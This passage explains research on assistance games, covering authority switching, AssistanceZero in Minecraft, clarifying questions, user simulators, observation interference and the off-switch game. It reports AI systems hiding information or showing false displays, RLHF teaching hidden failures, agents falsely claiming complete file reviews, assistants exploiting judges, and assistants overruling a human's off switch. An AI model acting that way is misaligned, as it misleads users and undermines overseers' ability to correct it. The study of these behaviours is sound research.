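The human and the assistant can take turns instead of sharing control at every moment, as with a car's autopilot. They need a rule for when to switch. Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip Co-op* (2025) models the switching as a game in which both players have the same objective and the human has more authority. Their *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) simplifies the rule.

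If the human is in control, the assistant can take over only when both agree. If the assistant is in control, the two can agree to switch back, or the human can try to take over alone, which succeeds with probability p. This probability represents how ready the human is to intervene. A switch carries a penalty h for the human, for example in attention, and a penalty a for the assistant.

Let D be the amount that the pair would save from now on if the human steered instead of the assistant. Compared with leaving the assistant in control, the options are worth:

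- human takes over alone: p × D − h
- both agree to switch: D − h − a

Suppose h is 0.3, a is 0.2 and p is 0.7. The human should take over alone once D reaches 0.43, and an agreed switch becomes better once D exceeds 0.67. Taking over alone is the best option at some value of D only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers use this threshold to decide when to alert an inattentive operator.

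When the human is less alert, with p at 0.3, taking over alone is worthwhile only when D is at least 1, but an agreed switch is worthwhile once D exceeds 0.5. Between these values, neither player gains by acting alone, because the human's attempt would probably fail and the assistant's request would achieve nothing if the human did not respond. Leaving the assistant in control is therefore an equilibrium, but it is not the optimal policy pair. Banik and Hovakimyan's rule keeps the assistant in control until D reaches h/p, which is 1 here, even though the pair would do better by agreeing to switch earlier.

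They tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height in three seconds. The simulated human steered quickly but at a high cost, and the assistant steered more slowly and cheaply. Over 1,000 random starts, the average costs were:

| Who steers | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| always the human | 43.2 | 0 |
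| always the assistant | 45.6 | 0 |
| the human whenever the drone is far off target | 55.3 | 0.92 |

A rule that called in the human whenever the drone was far off target performed worse than never switching at all. The rule ignores both the penalty for switching and the chance that the human will not respond.

The new rule saved 6% compared with leaving the human in control throughout. But the rule was given p, which the researchers had set in advance for each phase of the descent. With a real operator, the assistant would have to estimate p by counting how often the person steps in, and p could change as the person became tired or came to trust the machine.

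## Does it work with real people and large sets of goals?

Most of the assistants described above chose among a handful of goals, such as four recipes or six objects in a container. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and then tested it with people. The game is set in Minecraft, where players build things from blocks. The human sees a transparent blueprint of a house and tries to build the house. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions, but not the blueprint.

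The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. At every step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, and the researchers set some of them aside for testing.

Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that stone belongs in an empty location, placing it there earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. Some kinds of help require little information. Once the human has outlined the foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific knowledge of the house.

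### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do almost nothing

If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that tries out actions and makes those that lead to more reward more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it hardly helped when it could not.

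The researchers think PPO failed because it had to learn to infer the human's goal house and to act on that inference at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is noisy because it includes points from the human's blocks, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do neither.

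PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more of it by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Predicting first, then planning

The new method, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules, including what each move does and which positions win. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what a block will earn, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

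- **goal:** the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- **human action:** how likely each action by the human is
- **value:** how much reward the pair can expect from now on
- **policy:** which actions by the assistant look promising

The network's goal output gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These numbers are enough to estimate the reward for placing or breaking a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in the block's location.

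To choose an action, the assistant simulates many ways the game could continue:

1. It picks an action of its own, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and promising ones it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out where the blocks would then be and estimates the reward from the predicted goal.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where it uses the value output to estimate the rest.

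The assistant is more likely to take actions that the search has picked more often. Each simulated human action changes the predicted goal, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching the human.

During training, the assistant plays many games with the modelled human. The training program has the blueprint, so it can correct the network's goal predictions. It corrects the other outputs using the human's actual moves, the rewards that followed and the search results. The network tended to fit the houses it had most recently trained on, so the researchers also penalized large departures from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing this penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%. Without a memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing.

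Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with the same modelled human in 1,000 games, using houses that did not appear in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and removals | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The search was important for training the assistant, but the trained network did equally well without it, choosing actions from its policy output alone.

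### Which model of the human to train with

The assistant learns to help whatever human it trains with, so a poor model could produce an assistant that does not help real people. To compare models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then tested eight models, of which these four show the main differences:

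| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, maximizing reward | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, maximizing reward | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, a mixture | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly. Small errors seem to accumulate in such a model, because each one can lead it into a situation that the recorded players never faced.

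The mixture, piKL, searches for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's predictions, so it tends to choose actions a person might take. A single setting controls the balance between reward and imitation. The modelled human built faster than real people when reward had more weight, and more slowly when imitation did. The researchers chose a setting in between that nearly matched people's speed.

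They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with reward-maximizing models did worst. This agrees with the results from Overcooked. The imitation model predicted single actions slightly better than piKL but produced less helpful assistants, so a model's accuracy in predicting single actions doesn't fully determine how helpful an assistant trained with it will be.

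### Sixteen people and an expert helper

Sixteen people then took part in the final test. Each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by imitation. No assistant could see the blueprint, and the participants did not know which assistant they had.

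The imitation-trained assistant went through the first stages of standard chatbot training. It learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, then to copy the recorded expert helper. With the piKL human model, it built about 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179.

People rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Laidlaw and colleagues show this reduction in a chart but do not state the number.

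Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too high. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest, though nobody programmed it to do so. The modelled human seldom breaks a block that belongs in the house, so a broken block is strong evidence of a mistake. Walls in the training houses are usually level, which suggests that the other extra blocks are mistakes too.

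Sixteen people is a small sample, and they all had an exact plan in front of them. The study also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. The researchers considered RLHF hard to apply here because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left is helpful.

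### A good response without an agreed convention

Because only the assistant learns, AssistanceZero approximates the best response to the modelled human rather than the optimal pair of policies. The assistant doesn't have to choose among conventions, because a model based on recorded players already includes some of their habits. Coordination may also be easier in this game than elsewhere, since a human who places stone somewhere usually wants stone there. In the example with two unmarked buttons, by contrast, recordings of one person would teach the assistant only that person's code.

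The results are good evidence that an assistant that plays a best response to a realistic model of human behaviour can help people it has never worked with. They do not show how much better a pair could do if both players adapted, because the modelled human never learns how the assistant interprets its actions. A regular user might learn, for example, to start with one corner of every room because the assistant can infer the rest from it.

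In an earlier project, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward and colleagues did train both players together. Only one agent in each pair knew the task, and the pairs invented ways of asking and answering questions through their actions. This helps partners who learned the behaviour together, but a newcomer may not understand it, as with the private codes in Hanabi.

### When the actions are messages

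A conversation with a language-model assistant can also be an assistance game, with messages as the actions. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models this way in 2025. In their outline, one language model plays a user with a task, the assistant talks with this user, and another model that knows the task judges whether the assistant completed it.

The user's goal may also change during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-universe assistance game, which replaces the single fixed goal with a set of goals written in ordinary language. A user may start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

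Nobody can list all such goals in advance, so their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals as the conversation goes on and to remove those that no longer fit. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs. The more likely set in each pair gets two winning points, and the other set gets two losing points. The method estimates a set's plausibility by dividing its winning points by its total points. A set that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 6/8, or 0.75.

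Proposing the right goal seems to be harder than recognizing it. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the method of comparing candidates picked the correct answer from 20 options every time, while directly asking a model for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as without any comparisons.

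Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models simulated the users and scored the results. The scores agreed well with human ratings in a small check, but no real user worked with the assistant. The researchers don't claim that the method finds an optimal policy.

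### Is the question worth asking?

A question can prevent a mistake, but it also takes up the user's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat this choice as part of an assistance game. Their method, REVOIR, works without further training of the language model:

1. The model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation.
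2. It estimates how well the best available action would satisfy the user, averaged over these guesses.
3. It proposes several questions, simulates the user's answer to each, updates the guesses and estimates how good the best action would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, and asks only if the result is better than acting now.

Suppose the assistant gives tea a probability of 70% and coffee 30%. The right drink scores 1, the wrong drink scores 0, and asking and answering a question subtracts 0.1. Bringing tea immediately has an expected score of 0.7, while asking first has 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the probability of tea were 95%, it should bring tea without asking.

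Now suppose the user can send back a wrong drink, which also lowers the payoff by 0.1. Bringing tea is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should act first and let the user correct it. If making the wrong drink lowers the payoff by another 0.5, the value of acting falls to 0.82 and asking is better again.

Many other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, which can lead to pointless questions. Asking which newspaper the user will read may resolve a lot of uncertainty, but REVOIR gives that question no value because the answer does not change which drink to bring.

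Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model simulating the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer did not replace REVOIR, because the model asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings.

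The other test involved cooking in a simulated home for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so the way it used the answers must have mattered too.

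REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it act too soon. Suppose there are four equally likely drinks, the right one earns 1, and water always earns 0.6. Each question halves the possibilities and subtracts 0.1 from the reward. After one question, the assistant would still have only an even chance of choosing the right drink, so water would remain the best choice, now worth 0.5. REVOIR would therefore serve water immediately, even though asking two questions would identify the drink and earn 0.8. The researchers list this short horizon and the lack of tests with real users as limitations.

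### Training assistants to ask

A model can also learn through practice which questions are useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant this way for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who had the full description, and its reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final version. The researchers do not call this an assistance game, but it has the same structure, because only the user knows the goal and the assistant's reward depends on it.

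When an assistant with 8 billion parameters had one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask anything, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from guessing better. The assistant learned less well when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details.

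The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 sessions. In each session, the person looked at a picture, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, the final images matched the pictures significantly better, although people answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is the most direct evidence so far that training on a hidden goal can improve a language model's questions to real people. But the participants were copying a picture they could see, much as the Minecraft players followed a blueprint.

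Other work trains models with rewards for gaining information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds such a reward to the one for the final outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that use software tools, and aims for questions that both reduce uncertainty and improve tool use.

### The choice of simulated user

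Like AssistanceZero, all these methods rely on a model of the human. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They trained copies of the same small language model, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

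Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study of writing tasks, the 283 participants preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58% of the time. Making the realistic user model larger significantly improved the resulting assistant, but making the role-playing model larger did not.

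Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing user, which behaved too cooperatively and predictably. Yet Pranav M R and colleagues also used a role-playing user, and their assistant did improve with people. This is probably because their simulated user only had to answer factual questions about an image, which leaves little room for unrealistic behaviour. In the writing tasks, the user had to react to drafts and steer the conversation. Similarly, on a benchmark built from real conversations, Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in mathematics and programming.

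Their experiment is close to the training method Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed, since it uses a hidden goal, a simulated user and judges who know the goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge, which produced better assistants with less computation.

None of these studies tested the main advantage that Laidlaw and colleagues expect assistance games to have over RLHF. Under RLHF, a model can earn a high rating by making a bad answer look good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's actual goal, so fooling the user should gain nothing. But in practice another language model usually has to judge whether the assistant has met that goal, and the assistant might learn to deceive the judge instead. Suh and colleagues note that an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge's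 biases, so they used different judges for training and testing.

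## What goes wrong when the assistant knows things the human does not?

In most of the games so far, only the human has had private information. But an assistant that runs programs or searches the web for someone often sees things the person does not. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant with exactly the human's goals would ever choose to leave the human less informed, and found three reasons it might.

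### What counts as interference

Suppose the assistant brings a box of eggs from the pantry and can put it down with the date facing either the cook or the wall. Turning the date to the wall is an example of observation interference, because the cook learns less even though the eggs and the reward are the same either way.

The definition compares signals in a way that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had only the first could produce the second from it, perhaps with a random draw. A thermometer that shows 38.6 degrees is more informative than a warning light that comes on above 38, because anyone can work out from the reading whether the light is on, but can't work out the exact reading from the light. Some signals can't be ranked this way, such as a thermometer reading and a blood test, because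 each gives a doctor information that the other doesn't.

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another action would change the world in the same way and earn the same immediate reward, but give the human a more informative signal no matter what the human does. An assistant that says nothing because speaking would delay dinner is therefore not interfering. The definition does not depend on what the human already knows, so hiding the date from a cook who has just read it still counts as interference. The researchers consider this a minor flaw that does not affect their results.

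Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give the human false beliefs. Suppose the eggs are off on one morning in ten and the assistant always turns the date to the wall. A cook who knows this believes there is a 10% chance that the eggs are off. The cook's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things the cook considers 10% likely happen 10% of the time, but they are less certain than they would be if the date were visible. Emmons and colleagues proved that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can always form calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes. A human who doesn't know the policy can also do so with an accurate prior over the assistant's possible policies.

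Few real users know their assistant's policy. Suppose the assistant turns the egg box so that the date faces the wall only when the eggs are bad. A cook who knows this can tell from the blank side that the eggs are bad. But a cook who thinks the box ended up that way by chance still believes there is only a 10% risk, so she uses the eggs, and they are bad every time the date is hidden.

### Hiding something to send a signal

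In the first example from Emmons and colleagues, the human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics processors. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some are compatible with the other software on the computer. The human sees a list of available versions but does not know which are compatible. The assistant knows but cannot tell the human, and can only remove versions from the list before the human sees it. Installing a version that is both available and compatible earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

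If the assistant removes nothing, the human has to guess. In the paper's version of the game, every combination with at least one workable version is equally likely, so a guess succeeds about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes all the incompatible versions, any choice from the list succeeds. Every optimal policy pair in this game requires interference. The human does not need to know about the interference, because someone who assumes the list is complete will also pick a version that works.

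This seems to conflict with a classic theorem that more information never lowers the reward a single decision maker can expect, since they can always ignore what they don't need. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) extends the idea to a general class of games in which all players benefit from more information. According to Emmons and colleagues, this class includes games with a shared reward, but its players move only once, at the same time, and cannot affect what the others see.

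In the CUDA game, the assistant chooses what to hide based on what it knows, so its choice is the human's only clue to which versions are compatible. A human who sees the full list learns which versions are available but loses that clue, and cannot recover it by ignoring part of the list.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, whereas from the full list they would learn which versions exist. The human can't work out either list from the other, so removing versions is not a less informative policy than showing them all, even though each removal is interference when considered alone.

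Every game provably has an optimal policy pair without interference at the level of whole policies. At each step, the assistant in this pair makes the choice that leaves the human least uncertain about the world, among all choices that can be part of an optimal pair. If a more informative choice with the same effects existed, the human could blur the extra information and act as before, so that choice would also belong to an optimal pair. But it would leave the human even less uncertain, which contradicts how the original choice was selected.

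However, the human may need to know an unusual code to interpret what they see. In another of the paper's examples, a display shows a random number from −20 to 0 when it is cold outside and from 0 to 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information can replace this number with its own estimate of the temperature. The human learns more from the estimate, but only if they know that the number is now an estimate. The paper's definition of interference for whole policies is also very broad. Under this definition, an assistant that knows a door is locked and does not try the handle is interfering, because the human could have learned about the lock by seeing the attempt fail.

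Interference is unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, so that the human could work out everything the assistant sees. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and -2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth -0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches the log on, even though the log will sometimes show that the installation failed.

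### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere to learn something from the human. In the paper's example, a user has two computing jobs. The user picks one of two machines for the first job, and the assistant later picks a machine for the second. Each machine is built around either a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), made by AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know the user's preferences. Getting the preferred kind of machine for the second job earns 10, and getting the preferred brand for the first job earns 1.

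Suppose both machines on offer for the first job are CPU machines, one of each brand. If the user simply picks their favourite brand, the assistant learns nothing about whether they prefer GPUs. But the assistant can change the display so that one of the machines appears to be a GPU machine. The user's choice then reveals the more important preference, although the user ends up with a random brand. If all preferences are equally likely, the average rewards are:

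| What happens at the first job | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display, user picks the favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display, user picks the favourite kind | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, user follows a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, user also states the preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the user picks the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever their brands. This is a pedagogic action, like making one paperclip and one staple in the earlier example. The code makes the false display unnecessary, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because the user would have to ignore which machine they want. They proved that in some games, every optimal pair requires either interference or a human who acts against their immediate preferences in this way.

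This interference is harder to defend than shortening a list. The display shows a machine that does not exist, and it counts as interference even at the level of whole policies. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant with one decision to make could just ask the user, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions, where constant questions would be a nuisance. The false display is optimal in their model partly because the game ends after the second job. A user who discovered the trick might stop trusting the display, and the model gives the assistant no reason to avoid this loss of trust.

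### Leaving out details for someone who makes mistakes

The last incentive comes from human error, and it can arise when neither player has private information. For example, a user has to run a command with one of two options. The wrong option earns 0, and the right one earns either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which reveals the right option and its value, or a short summary, which reveals only the right option. The summary is less informative, so showing it counts as interference.

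The user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and so picks the better option more reliably when more depends on it:

| | Chance of picking the right option | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual, right option worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full manual, right option worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full manual, overall | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary, right option worth 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual makes the user careless whenever it shows that little is at stake. The summary avoids this but raises the average reward by less than 2%, because most of the mistakes it prevents would have lowered the reward only slightly.

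In Emmons and colleagues' model of the example, the user understands both documents perfectly, and only the size of the stakes affects how reliably they choose. This doesn't match their explanation that people are more likely to misread a long manual. The example therefore supports leaving out information about how much a choice matters, not keeping instructions short.

The most erratic users, those with β below about 0.77, do better with the full manual, because an unreliable person benefits from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues proved that for any single decision, more information is at least as good as less when β is small enough. When β is large, withholding information is better if it would show only how much better the best option is, and not which option is best. As β grows further, the user makes almost no mistakes and the advantage of withholding shrinks towards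 zero.

Economists have found a related reason to withhold information. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, study someone who finds processing information tiring and can ignore part of it. In their main example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". When paying attention takes moderate effort, the teacher can improve the student's score by withholding some information so that the student concentrates on what matters most.

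But the teacher in this model cares only about the score, while the student also cares about the effort. If the teacher counted the effort too, full information would be best, because the student could choose what to ignore. The reward in an assistance game is supposed to include everything the human cares about, so the result applies mainly to assistants whose designers left the human's effort out of the reward.

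### What a communication channel changes

Whether a communication channel removes the incentive to interfere depends on which player can send messages. Emmons and colleagues assume that messages are free and unlimited.

| Reason to interfere | If the human plays optimally | If the assistant can send messages | If the human can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To signal what the assistant knows | remains | disappears | remains |
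| To learn the human's preference | disappears, but may need a code | remains | disappears |
| To reduce the human's mistakes | disappears | remains | remains |

An assistant that can write "version 12 will work" has no reason to shorten the list. A message from the human would not help in that case, because the human knows nothing that the assistant needs. In the example with the two jobs, the human has the missing information, so the human needs to be able to send messages. An assistant that can send messages can ask about GPUs, but a human who can't send them can answer only by choosing a machine. Messages in either direction don't help with the manual, because neither player knows anything that the other does not.

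Emmons and colleagues proved that when the human and the assistant can each communicate with the other, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with the human's observations, and the human takes those observations at face value and never gives up immediate reward to send a signal. Sharing all information also makes the game easier to solve, because it turns a decentralized POMDP into an ordinary one.

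The researchers expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because real messages take effort and the other player may misunderstand them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a channel with limited capacity can also have unexpected effects, such as making an assistant less willing to let the human switch it off.

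### How much does hiding cost?

In the CUDA game, the assistant loses nothing by hiding the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding destroys useful information. The human chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some or all of the products. The assistant can hide products, and the human then picks among the rest using the Boltzmann model. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, treating any quality it cannot see as 0.5.

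Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the assistant could see two qualities and the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products and so make the choice for the human, even though the assistant knew less than the human did. When the human chose more reliably, hiding fewer products was better. An assistant that could see none of the qualities did worse with every product it hid. The more qualities the assistant could see, the more it gained from hiding products.

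The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing, reliable human | Assistant sees all five qualities, reliable human | Assistant sees all five qualities, random human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When the assistant sees everything on its side and the human is reliable, hiding two or three products is best, raising the average from 1.33 to 1.42. If the assistant could tell the human the second qualities, the average would rise to 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little more than half of that gain.

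No people took part in this experiment. The closest test with people is *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,600 people played a game about containing a forest fire. On each turn, a trained program limited the player's options to the burning tiles it rated highly, and the player chose one to put out. With the best setting, people did about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the program by itself.

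The program faded the tiles it ruled out but left them visible, so the players could see the whole fire and knew that the program had limited their choices. Everyone knew the goal, so this was not an assistance game. Still, the study suggests that an assistant can get much of the benefit of a shorter list without hiding anything. In the CUDA game, the assistant could grey out the incompatible versions.

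### Does this happen outside the examples?

The researchers built these small examples to isolate one incentive at a time. The CUDA game is the most realistic of the three, except that the assistant cannot say anything. An app store that leaves out apps that won't run on your phone does much the same thing as that assistant, and few people object. The false display assumes the user will never find out, and the short summary brings only a small gain. Emmons and colleagues proved that these incentives can exist, but not that they are common or large.

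Taking observations at face value is harmless in the CUDA game itself. But the human is left believing that the missing versions do not exist, which could matter later, for example if they replace the software that made a version incompatible. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference.

A human who takes observations at face value is in more danger if the assistant learns from that human's ratings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for RLHF with a human who sees only part of the assistant's work. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 1, a failure −2, and not trying 0. After a failure, the assistant can hide the error message, leaving the log empty. The human thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure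 and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, so the human rates an empty log −0.4. An assistant that tries the installation and hides any failure then gets an average rating of 0.3, although the true average value is −0.5. RLHF would teach the assistant to try and then hide failures, even though not trying would be better.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant wastes effort to look good, for example by printing long logs that the human would rather not read. They proved that if what the human sees depends only on the state of the world, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not under the true reward must have at least one of these faults. The gap between rating and reward disappears if the human knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly, much as in the result about calibrated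 beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed in four small simulated cases. Training that accounted for what the human could see found the best policy in three of them.

The assistant that switched on the log faced a similar task but had no reason to hide a failure, because it shared the human's reward, which falls when a misled human makes a bad decision.

Current systems do leave their users less informed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve language models to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. Every model could read the files in full, and nothing in the instructions encouraged dishonesty. But the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either falsely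 claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

An honest report would have told the user more without changing the review itself, so this behaviour resembles observation interference. But it does not fit any of the three incentives, because a false claim of completeness does not signal anything useful, reveal the user's preferences or make the decision easier. It also gives the user unwarranted confidence in a review that may have missed something. Smyth and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training can reward the appearance of success, which is closer to the problem Lang and colleagues describe. A communication channel would not solve it, because these agents already had one and used it to give misleading reports.

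## When does the assistant defer, and when does it wrongly overrule the human?

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether an assistant that is unsure what the human wants would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled.

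### The off-switch game

The assistant has a plan, and only the human knows what the plan is worth. The assistant can carry it out immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the assistant off.

Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who never errs would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The assistant shares the human's reward, so it gains 4 by letting the human veto the plan.

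Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the assistant's other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information about the plan.

The gain shrinks as the assistant becomes surer of the plan or the human errs more often:

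| Chance that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time | Wait, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

In this example, waiting is better than acting only if the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. An assistant that is 99% sure its plan is good will therefore overrule a human who errs 5% of the time.

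The paper's general formula covers an assistant whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is

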